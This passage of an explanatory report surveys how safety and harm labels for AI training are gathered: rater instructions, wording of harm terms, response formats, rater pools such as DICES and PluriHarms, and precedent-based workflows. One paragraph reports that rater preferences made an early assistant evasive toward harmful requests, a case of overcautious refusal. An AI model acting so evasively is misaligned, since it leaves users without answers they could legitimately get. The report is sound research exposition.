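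The researchers acknowledge that two value dimensions cannot cover everything people disagree about. They chose these two as a minimum test, because if ordinary datasets can't capture even such broad differences, they are unlikely to capture finer ones. Passing the test is weaker evidence that they do capture finer ones, since two people who both keep the fast, and would both score as traditional, may still disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about it. The candidate answers also depend on how the model represents diverse values. If its "traditional" answer reads like a caricature, traditional raters may reject it, and the data will make them look more secular than they are.

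### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

Once the cases are ready, the developer has to decide whose idea of harm the raters should apply. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Descriptive instructions invite raters to use their own understanding, as in "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Prescriptive instructions require everyone to apply one definition written by the task's author.

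Descriptive data, like a survey, can show how many people find the joke harmful and which groups object to it. A developer can also use them to train a model to predict the spread of opinion. But they require many respondents. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. Mistakes are also hard to spot, since an unusual label may be a sincere opinion or an accidental click.

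Prescriptive data suit a company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and the company can fix both problems. People outside the company can also read the rules and object to them. But the rules take a lot of work to write. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even long rules leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgment, and the rules may ignore minority views if nobody from the minority helped to write them.

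Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter in an experiment with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive: personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
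| Prescriptive question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group had a definition and had to say whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech". Its members agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Raters given a short definition apparently still fall back on their own views.

Many datasets come from tasks that sound as if they have one right answer, but whose instructions don't give enough detail to determine it. Röttger and colleagues call the result an "undesirable middle ground". A company can't rely on such labels to enforce a policy, because raters applied different standards. Researchers can't treat them as a survey of opinion either, because some raters gave their own view while others guessed what the task's author wanted.

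For the preference comparisons that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, Anthropic did not define "helpful" or "harmless" and largely let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. This was reasonable for their purpose of testing a training method, but the method turned the raters' private definitions into a single score for each answer. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the public dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt and no record of which rater made which choice. Researchers therefore cannot use it to check whether two raters meant the same thing by "harmless".

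Relying on the raters' common sense also had a side effect. Anthropic reported later in 2022 that the raters had tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, which had made the assistant evasive. Written guidelines could have specified whether raters should prefer a bare refusal or one with an explanation.

### "Hateful", "offensive" and "toxic"

Even with the same approach, a developer can change the data by changing one word in the question. In *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that raters distinguish between "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic", which researchers often treat as interchangeable names for harmful content.

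Four of the same five researchers published detailed counts in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (2025). The data covered 3,481 social media comments on political news. Five workers from a pool of 608 on Mechanical Turk judged each comment, and each worker decided separately whether each of three terms applied:

- "Hateful" meant expressing hatred towards a group, or intending to insult or humiliate its members.
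- "Offensive" meant containing hurtful, derogatory or obscene comments.
- "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make readers leave the discussion.

The researchers looked closely at 823 comments that were directed at someone or something. A majority of raters called 148 of them hateful, 288 offensive and 281 toxic. (The paper's list of totals swaps the last two figures, but its overlap counts add up to the ones given here.) "Offensive" and "toxic" overlapped fairly closely, with 216 comments in common, but "hateful" was much narrower. A developer who used "offensive" as a stand-in for "hateful" would flag nearly twice as many comments, and 61% of those would not be hateful by the raters' judgment.

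Each rater saw all three definitions, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions they would not otherwise have made. The definitions also differed in more than the main word, so the study can't separate the effect of "toxic" from that of "likely to make readers leave". The latter phrase is also awkward because raters couldn't know who left. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a study in which tweets that a widely used toxicity detector marked as toxic drew more replies than others.

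Alpha stayed below 0.5 for all three terms. The general tendency of a comment's five raters to use a label had a larger estimated effect on the result than any feature of the comment, such as sarcasm or name-calling. But this estimate compares raters who never use the label with raters who always use it, so it exaggerates the difference between typical raters.

Two words can also seem interchangeable for some cases but not for others. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters scored posts for how offensive and how racist they were. The correlation between the two scores was 0.84 across all the posts, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, but only 0.41 for posts in African American English and 0.31 for posts with vulgar language. Using one question for both because the overall correlation is high would be a bad mistake for the posts most at risk of unfair removal.

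The layout of a question can have a similar effect. *HateDay* asked raters to put each tweet into one of three classes: hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues let raters choose several labels, and majorities called 112 comments both hateful and offensive. Under *HateDay*'s scheme, each of those comments could have only one of the two labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) named the general problem and found, in experiments on tweets, that the way labels were collected affected both the labels and the models trained on them.

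### Does training raters improve the measurement?

When raters disagree, a project manager can bring them together to discuss the instructions. In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) did this for two datasets of internet memes, one about COVID-19 and one about American politics. Their 15 raters were linguists or experts in language processing. They judged how harmful a meme was and whether its target was a person, an organisation, a community or society as a whole.

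All the raters first labelled the same 200 memes, 100 from each dataset. They then discussed their disagreements and labelled those memes again. After that, they labelled the full datasets of about 3,500 memes each, with three raters per meme. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa.

| | COVID-19: harm | COVID-19: target | Politics: harm | Politics: target |
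| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Same memes, after discussion | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Full datasets | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The rise in the second row is weak evidence on its own, because the raters had just discussed those memes and could remember what the group had decided. The third row is better evidence because agreement barely fell on the full datasets, so the raters had learned something they could apply to memes they had not discussed.

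The raters may have learned to apply the definition properly. Agreement about targets rose as much as agreement about harm, and deciding whether a meme attacks a politician or a party has little to do with values. The low initial agreement about targets suggests that many raters had misunderstood the task.

But they may also have learned to conform. Fifteen people with similar professional backgrounds could settle on habits that another fifteen would not, perhaps by following whoever argued most confidently. *MOMENTA* had no second group for comparison. A developer could check for conformity by training two groups separately and comparing their labels. High agreement within each group but low agreement between them would point to it.

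Even agreement between the groups would not show that the definition was good. The guidelines counted damage to someone's public image as harm and described harmful memes as pointing out vices and allegations "based on verified or unfounded claims". Under those rules, a truthful meme about a corrupt politician could count as harmful. Raters can learn to apply this rule consistently even though many voters would reject it. The higher kappa therefore shows better reliability, which helps a developer who wants this rule enforced. A developer who wanted to know what people consider harmful would not find out, because the discussion removed that information before anyone recorded it. Some workflows build in discussion and keep the arguments as well as the verdicts.

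### What each response format keeps

Raters also need a way to answer. Five common formats preserve different parts of a judgment.

| Format | What the rater gives | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | "Harmful" or "not harmful" | Which side of the rater's line the case falls on | How harmful it is, and how sure the rater is |
| Ordinal scale | One of several worded levels | Rough severity | Differences within a level, and the distance between levels |
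| Anchored continuous scale | A point on a line marked with examples | Finer severity, relative to the examples | How sure the rater is |
| Range | The lowest and highest plausible points | Severity and the rater's own uncertainty | The reason for the uncertainty |
| Pairwise choice | The better or worse of two cases | Their order | How far apart they are, and whether either is acceptable |

Yes/no labels are quick and suit a filter that must either block a message or let it through. But two raters who both think a joke is mildly hurtful can give opposite answers if one has a lower threshold for "harmful". An ordinal scale helps, but raters may read its levels differently. The scale in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) lists "very toxic", "toxic", "I'm not sure" and "not toxic", in that order. Converting these answers to 3, 2, 1 and 0 treats doubt as a mild degree of toxicity.

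UC Berkeley's *Measuring Hate Speech* dataset instead uses ten ordinal questions about narrower matters, including insult, humiliation, violence and dehumanisation. The researchers combined the answers into one continuous score and adjusted it for differences between raters, so that a severe rater does not make a comment look worse. The dataset covers 39,565 comments and 7,912 raters. This method requires ten answers for each judgment, and researchers still have to decide how much each component counts towards the combined score.

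A point two-thirds of the way along a continuous scale may mean different things to different people. Chen, Weld and Zhang's Goldilocks method marks the scale with examples that people have already rated. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, compared such examples with worded labels on three tasks, using ten raters per item. Examples reduced the average disagreement about the toxicity of online comments from 0.073 to 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also helped when raters judged how filling a meal looked. But they increased disagreement from 0.028 to 0.044 when raters guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone already understands a scale in years, so replacing the numbers with faces made the task harder.

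Anchors also risk making raters conform. Someone has to decide where the example comments belong on the scale, and raters who disagree must still judge other comments against those placements.

In the full Goldilocks method, the rater also gives a range. The rater moves a marker up from the bottom of the scale until the examples are no longer clearly less toxic than the new comment, then moves a second marker down from the top until the examples are no longer clearly more toxic. The range between the markers covers the positions the rater can't confidently rule out.

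When raters give ranges instead of single points, a developer can distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. Suppose one rater places the joke between 0.2 and 0.3 and another places it between 0.6 and 0.7. Both are fairly sure, but they disagree. If both had answered 0.2 to 0.7, they would agree that the joke is hard to place. The average position is 0.45 in both cases. In Chen's experiments, the width of the ranges was almost uncorrelated with the disagreement between raters who gave single points. A developer therefore can't use disagreement within a crowd to estimate how unsure its members are.

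Chen also checked the ranges against direct comparisons, in which other raters said which of two items was more toxic or that they could not tell. Ranges predicted these answers modestly better than single points did, with an average error of 0.33 against 0.37. Before bonuses, Chen paid five cents for a range and three cents for a point.

Pairwise choice spares raters from interpreting a scale, because they only have to say which of two answers is worse. But the less harmful answer may still be very harmful. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. A developer therefore can't determine from comparisons alone where acceptable answers begin.

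The number of pairs also grows quickly. Ten cases make 45 pairs, and 100 cases make 4,950. Best-worst scaling can save effort by showing a rater, say, four cases and asking which is the most harmful and which the least. Those two choices order five of the six pairs. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated this procedure in rounds and obtained robust rankings, but found it too expensive for large tasks and used the rankings to look for a cheaper form of direct rating.

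## Choosing the raters, and what their backgrounds explain

Whatever the response format, the data describe the opinions of the people who answered, so a developer also has to decide whom to ask.

### Five kinds of rater pool

| Pool | Who is in it | What the results can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convenience pool | Whoever accepts the job | What these raters think, and how changing the task changes their answers |
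| Quota sample | Set numbers of people from chosen groups | How the recruited members of those groups differ |
| Nationally representative sample | People who match the country on traits such as age and region | Roughly how common an opinion is in that country |
| People the content is about | Members of the community that a case mentions or targets | How the case looks to them |
| Experts | People who know a policy or subject well | Whether a case breaks the policy |

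A convenience pool is cheap and good enough for many experiments. Röttger and colleagues could compare three sets of instructions because they assigned raters to the sets at random. They could not have used the same pool to estimate what share of a country would call a post hateful.

Quotas provide enough raters from small groups to compare them with others, but they distort the overall percentage. Suppose 60% of people who keep a religious fast find a joke about it harmful, and 20% of other people do. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, 40% would find it harmful. If only 5% of the country keeps the fast, the national figure is 22%, so developers have to reweight the answers before using them to describe the public.

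A nationally representative sample, like the one Zhang and colleagues surveyed in five countries, would give about 22% directly. But if the developer draws ten raters from it at random for each case, about 60% of cases will have no rater who keeps the fast (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Recruiting only people who keep the fast solves that problem, but the results then can't support claims about the wider public.

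Experts can judge whether a reply breaks a policy they know well, but ordinary users may react to it differently.

### DICES: 104 ratings of every conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited raters by quota to study chatbot safety. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They wanted 120 American raters, ten in each of the 12 groups formed by combining three age groups with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White), and recruited 123.

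Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in each of the 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to even one question, the researchers counted that rater as calling the conversation unsafe.

The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation tasks. By the paper's count, 14 of the 19 were men and none was Latine. Those raters may have been careless, but someone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe would also have failed the same-label check, so this kind of quality filter can remove an opinion from the data.

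The final pool had 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial raters. That is a large pool for the field, but each group is still small. Even if the 22 Latine raters were a random sample of Latine Americans, the share of them who call a conversation unsafe could differ from the share among all Latine Americans by about 21 percentage points in either direction. Groups that combine race with another trait, such as age, are even smaller, and only two of the White raters were millennials.

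Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The company's own trust and safety experts were much stricter. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may well have spotted policy violations that the crowd missed. But the crowd may equally have noticed content that the policy forbids and not considered it unsafe. The expert labels are probably the better choice for a developer who wants to enforce the policy, but they would be poor evidence of what users find unsafe.

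A separate set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

### Agreement within a group and outside it

In the 350-conversation set, Latine raters agreed with one another most (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.215), and Asian and White raters agreed least (0.145 each). But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more than the others. The two measures probably differ because alpha corrects for chance, so it gives little weight to matches among people who usually answer "safe".

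High agreement inside a group doesn't make the group distinctive, since its members may agree just as well with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore divide one by the other:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and all other raters

An index of 1 means membership makes no difference. For Latine raters, the index is 0.215/0.189, or 1.14. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time.

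Among groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity alone, only Latine raters differed significantly from the shuffled results. More groups did when the researchers combined ethnicity with gender. White men (index 1.26) and Latine women (1.20) each agreed more within their own group than with outsiders, while White women (0.75) and Asian women (0.54) agreed less. The index for White raters as a whole, 0.91, does not show this difference between White men and White women.

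These results are fragile. Testing many groups produces some significant values by chance, and after a correction for this, only the index for White men, a group of nine raters, remained significant.

The evidence is stronger in D3, where 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. The indexes for North America (1.31), Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and Western Europe (1.22) all remained significant after the correction, as did the one for people aged 18 to 30 (1.07). Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the traits worth recruiting for depend on the task, with ethnicity combined with gender relevant for chatbot safety, and region and age for offensive comments.

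### Does culture add anything to demographics?

Raters from different regions differ in age and ethnicity as well as culture. To separate these influences, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo searched for safety datasets that recorded each rater's demographics and country (*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, 2026). Out of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets qualified, including D3 and DICES-990.

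They sorted countries into cultural zones using the two value dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used, traditional against secular-rational and survival against self-expression. They then modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + this rater's own tendency + this case's severity + error

Adding the cultural zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, so culture provides information that the usual demographics miss, though rather little about any one rater. In those six datasets, adding the zone reduced the variation in raters' own tendencies by about 6% on average.

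An average can still hide sharp splits on particular cases. The researchers divided countries into four quadrants by the two value dimensions and looked for cases that most people in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. About 10% of cases in most of the datasets met this criterion. One was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Of the 130 such conversations in DICES-990, 107 seemed unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the American raters.

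The 10% is a rough estimate, and it falls to about 3% under a stricter threshold. The method accepts quadrants with as few as three ratings. If all three are "unsafe", it estimates a 94% probability that most of the quadrant would agree, so the shared view of three raters can be mistaken for that of a whole culture. On graded scales, the researchers also counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe.

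### PluriHarms: borderline prompts and detailed questionnaires

Country and ethnicity are crude descriptions of a person. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected much more about each rater and chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about. They built the set in three steps:

1. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). Starting from a request about illegal gun sales, the mildest version asks about the legal steps for buying a gun, and a middle one asks whether private sales are really untraceable. This gave 62,612 prompts.
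2. Two specialised models tagged every prompt with 16 kinds of harmful action, 7 kinds of harmful effect and 39 categories of human values, such as privacy or fairness.
3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines candidate selections and keeps the best, picked 150 prompts. The researchers told it to take 64% of them from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% from each extreme, and to cover the actions, effects and values evenly.

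The raters were a convenience sample from Prolific, all based in the United States and most of them White. Of the 108 people who took part, eight failed attention checks. The other 100 each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. They also answered questionnaires about their background, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

The selection worked reasonably well. Ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8.

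Li and colleagues then asked what predicted the ratings. They report R², the share of the variation in ratings that a set of predictors accounts for, where 1 means all of it.

| Predictors | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Features of the prompt | 0.273 |
| Traits of the rater | 0.023 |
| Traits of the rater, and combinations of those traits | 0.069 |

Raters who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Some factors also interacted; for example, education strengthened the influence of empathy and similar traits.

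### Why the prompt does not matter twelve times as much as the rater

The figure 0.273 is about twelve times 0.023, but the two come from separate models. The prompt model adjusted for each rater's baseline, while the trait models adjusted for each prompt's baseline.

The prompt figure also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Their set runs from harmless questions to criminal requests, so ratings were bound to vary widely between prompts. If all 150 prompts had been at level 0.5, prompt features would probably have explained less of the variation, and rater traits would probably have explained a larger share of the rest.

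More importantly for contested concepts, a trait stays the same across all 150 of a person's ratings, so on its own it can explain only why some people give higher ratings on average. Suppose raters who keep the fast score the joke 30 points higher than other raters, and the two groups agree about the other 149 prompts. Their average ratings then differ by 0.2 points, and keeping the fast has an R² close to zero. The 30-point difference would still matter to a developer deciding whether a chatbot should tell that joke.

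The 0.069 doesn't capture this kind of effect either, because it covers combinations of one trait with another, such as education with empathy. Li and colleagues tested combinations of traits with prompt features in another model. Ethnicity had no detectable effect on its own, but it changed how much weight raters gave to child harm, criminal activity and self-harm. All these effects were small, at most 0.036 standard deviations, but that largest effect is for a broad category of prompts, and effects on single prompts could be larger.

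The trait results are also less certain than one might expect from 15,000 ratings, because the ratings came from only 100 people. The trait models had no separate term for each rater, so they treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of education, for example. This makes the effects look more statistically certain than they are. Some of the unexplained variation may also be inconsistency in the ratings, which a reanalysis of PluriHarms has since examined.

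### Learning from a person's own ratings

A developer can look at how raters judged other cases instead of asking about their backgrounds. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the remaining 50.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| Everyone's average ratings | 0.254 |
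| A summary of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

The group's average ratings barely improved the predictions, while the person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. GPT-5 did no better with the same information (an error of 0.195). An error of nearly 20 points out of 100 is still large, and a developer would rarely have 100 ratings from each user.

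It's also unclear how much of the gain has to do with raters' values. Someone who uses the top half of the scale for everything is easier to predict from a few of their ratings, even if those ratings show nothing about what they care about. The experiment didn't test a model given only a rater's demographics, so it can't show how much worse those predictions would have been.

### Who wants two comments treated alike?

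The studies so far asked raters about safety and offence, while *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) asked about fairness in content moderation. Raters saw pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that meant much the same but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. They could answer that deleting only one comment would be unfair, that deleting a particular one was more justifiable, or that deleting either one alone would be justifiable. They also guessed how the average American would answer.

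The researchers recruited 1,000 raters, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, and gave each rater 20 pairs from a set of 1,500. They had picked these pairs because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the results don't show how much people disagree about moderation in general.

The table gives odds ratios for answering that treating the two comments differently would not be unfair. A ratio below 1 means the first group was more likely to want both comments treated the same.

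| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10* | 1.13 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94* | 1.25 |
| White | Not White | 0.94* | 0.91 |
| Men | Women | 1.01* | 0.97* |

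\* Not statistically significant

(The paper's text describes the opposite age effect on raters' own opinions, but the direction given here follows its odds ratios.) The differences are modest. If 30% of graduates accepted different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of people with a high school education did. Independents wanted equal treatment more than supporters of either party did.

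Older raters were more likely to want equal treatment themselves but less likely to think that the average American wanted it. A developer who asks raters what "most people" would find fair may therefore see different patterns across groups than one who asks raters for their own view.

Lerner and colleagues also trained models on each group's answers separately. Most of the older labels they needed recorded only guesses about the average American, so the models learned those guesses rather than the raters' own opinions of fairness. Models trained on answers from different genders, races or age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a shared test.

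A model trained on a group's answers was not usually the best at predicting that group's answers. The model trained on White raters' answers predicted the other raters' answers with 58.4% accuracy, while the model trained on those raters' own answers was 55.6% accurate (guessing would give 50%). The amount of data from each group may partly explain this.

A majority vote among the group models did better than a single model trained on all the groups for eight of nine groups. The researchers suggest this may be because the vote gave each group equal weight. But combining several models often improves accuracy anyway, and they did not compare the vote with one among models trained on random groups.

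### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950, is the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from a group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out that White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic without this being true of every White rater. A developer needs to know how well a rater's group predicts that rater's answers.

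They tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For a third, they kept the shared components but assigned raters to groups at random.

The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or over the random groups. For women's labels, the three versions scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 on a 100-point measure of accuracy. One objection is that the models already had about 22 labels from each rater, so knowing the rater's group may have added no information. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can serve as a starting estimate when nothing else is known.

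A follow-up by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), dealt with that objection by testing a model on raters who were not in its training data. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations, and varied the information it received about the raters.

| Information added to the text | New texts, familiar raters | New raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
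| Age, gender, race and education | Some improvement | Almost none |
| An identification number | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost none |

An ID number could not have helped the model predict how an unfamiliar rater would rate, but demographics could have, and they didn't. For familiar raters, the researchers found that the improvement was largest for people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If only one rater is a Black woman in her sixties with a college degree, that description is enough to identify her. The model had used demographics to learn how individual raters rate, and had learned little about how demographic groups rate.

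Prabhakaran and colleagues found group patterns in the same ratings, so DICES has provided evidence for both sides of the dispute. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 45% of one group and 30% of another call the joke harmful. With enough raters the gap is clear, but the best guess for any member of either group is still "not harmful", so knowing the group wouldn't change the prediction. DICES also has only 104 raters, which gives a model few people from whom to learn group patterns, although the results were similar for a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters.

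Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023) and suggest that the datasets or model design might explain the difference. In that work, raters' demographics improved predictions of their individual ratings, but adding their identification numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone.

The content of the cases probably explains some of it too. The 2023 experiment used general toxic comments, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to help more when the comments are about the raters' own groups. They cite evidence that LGBTQ raters, for example, find homophobic content more toxic than other raters do. A group's ratings can also be higher than other raters' for some content and lower for other content. *Who and What?* (2026) describes research in which more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity scores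 than other raters did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. These differences would partly cancel when averaged over a mixed batch.

Recent work on harmful content also finds real but mostly weak associations between raters' backgrounds and their labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently helped to explain polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about American elections, the strongest association was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association between ideology and hate speech labels was 0.17.

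A better test would combine the strengths of these studies by using cases about particular groups, predicting the answers of raters who were not in the model's training data, and checking whether raters' real group labels give more accurate predictions than shuffled labels. It should also score predictions of the percentage of each group that gives each answer, because a model can get these percentages right and still be wrong about many individuals.

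A developer who recruits people who keep the fast needs to assume only that they are more likely than others to notice something wrong with the joke. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by culture as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, and they too warn against using the results to generalise about individuals. A developer who has a model answer for someone who keeps the fast, given only a demographic description, must make the stronger assumption that the description predicts that person's answers. The experiments with unfamiliar raters give little support for that assumption.

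## Workflows that collect reasons, precedents and criteria

A developer can ask raters for their reasons instead of guessing them from demographic descriptions. A rater who calls the joke about the fast harmful can say what information is missing, which earlier decisions the case resembles, or what a better reply would do. Giving these answers takes longer than clicking a label, and someone then has to turn them into a form that other raters or a model can use.

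### Unclear cases and real disagreements

Raters may disagree about the joke because nobody told them whether the user's colleagues keep the fast, in which case telling them could resolve the disagreement. If they know this and still differ over whether a chatbot should joke about religion, more background won't help, but talking to each other might.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) designed a workflow to tell these two situations apart. It builds on the ranges that raters give in the Goldilocks method.

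1. Several raters give a range for each case.
2. The developer calculates an ambiguity score and a disagreement score for each case.
3. If ambiguity is above a threshold, someone gathers context, such as the message to which a comment replied, and adds it to the case.
4. If disagreement is above a threshold, a new group of raters judges the case, discusses it live and writes a general guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The developer adds the guideline to the instructions.
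5. Raters judge the cases again, and the developer repeats the process if necessary.

Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity as the average width of the raters' ranges. Disagreement is harder to measure, because wide ranges often overlap by chance. For each pair of raters, they calculate the share of one rater's range that the other rater's range covers. They then subtract the share that would be covered if the other range were placed at random, which equals that range's width on a scale from 0 to 1. They add up these differences for each rater, average the totals and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement.

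The two raters in the earlier example placed the joke at 0.2 to 0.3 and at 0.6 to 0.7. Their ranges don't overlap, while chance would give an overlap of 0.1, so disagreement is 0.1. Ambiguity is also 0.1. If both had answered 0.2 to 0.7, their ranges would overlap completely, disagreement would be 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, and ambiguity would be 0.5. In that case, the developer should look for context before asking anyone to argue.

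Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies on 50 Wikipedia discussion comments, which raters judged for toxicity, and 50 word pairs, which raters judged for similarity. Separate groups of 25 raters worked without help, with added context, or with guidelines from earlier discussions. Among the most ambiguous tenth of cases, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for comments and 22.2% for word pairs.

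A tenth of 50 is only five cases, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again. That tendency probably doesn't fully explain the result. New raters also judged the most ambiguous cases with the guidelines and the most disputed cases with the context, and neither mismatched remedy produced a significant fall.

There is less evidence for the workflow as a whole. Chen and Zhang simulated it by applying a remedy only to the top tenth of cases for each score. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell slightly, but not significantly. Applying one remedy to every case was no better. Providing context for every comment reduced ambiguity but seemed to raise disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because raters who understood a comment better found more to disagree about.

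Discussion is also expensive. Four raters spent an hour on each set of ten cases and received $20 each, or $8 per case. Raters received 50 cents for a single toxicity rating.

For contested concepts, the main weakness is that discussion replaces people's own views with a shared rule, as it did in the meme study. One group wrote the guideline "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Someone whose family would be deported under a proposed policy might reject that, but a later rater who follows the instructions will apply the group's rule. A developer who wants people's own views should therefore keep the first round of ranges.

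### Deciding by precedent

Each discussion adds a guideline, and a long enough list becomes as hard to apply as a moderation manual. Courts in many countries get around this problem by comparing a new case with similar ones they have already decided. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) adapted this idea for crowd judgments.

1. Retrieve similar cases. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
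2. Select precedents. A rater marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. Derive the decision. The new case gets the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the closest precedent decides.

For the joke about the fast, the search might find a joke about giving up chocolate for Lent, which moderators kept, and a meme mocking people at prayer, which they removed. The rater only has to say which of these is similar enough to the fasting joke to count as a precedent, without defining harm.

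The experiment compared this procedure with judging by written rules. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Sixty people from Prolific, split into two groups by their experience of toxic content, rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang also ran both procedures with the language model GPT-4 Turbo in place of the raters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the precedents added.

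| Group | Gain with people | Gain with the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3* | 10.6* |
| Had seen toxic content but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic content and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

\* Not statistically significant

Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, because its moderators tend to leave doubtful comments up.

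Some of these gains rest on very little data. The r/Coronavirus raters judged a single batch of ten comments, with about three people using each method, so 23.3 points is roughly seven judgments out of 30. Raters spent 30 to 45 minutes on ten cases and earned $15. At three minutes or more per case, the method is better suited to disputed cases than to a whole dataset. The language model also had to be queried separately for each of the 15 retrieved cases.

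### Do precedents entrench past decisions?

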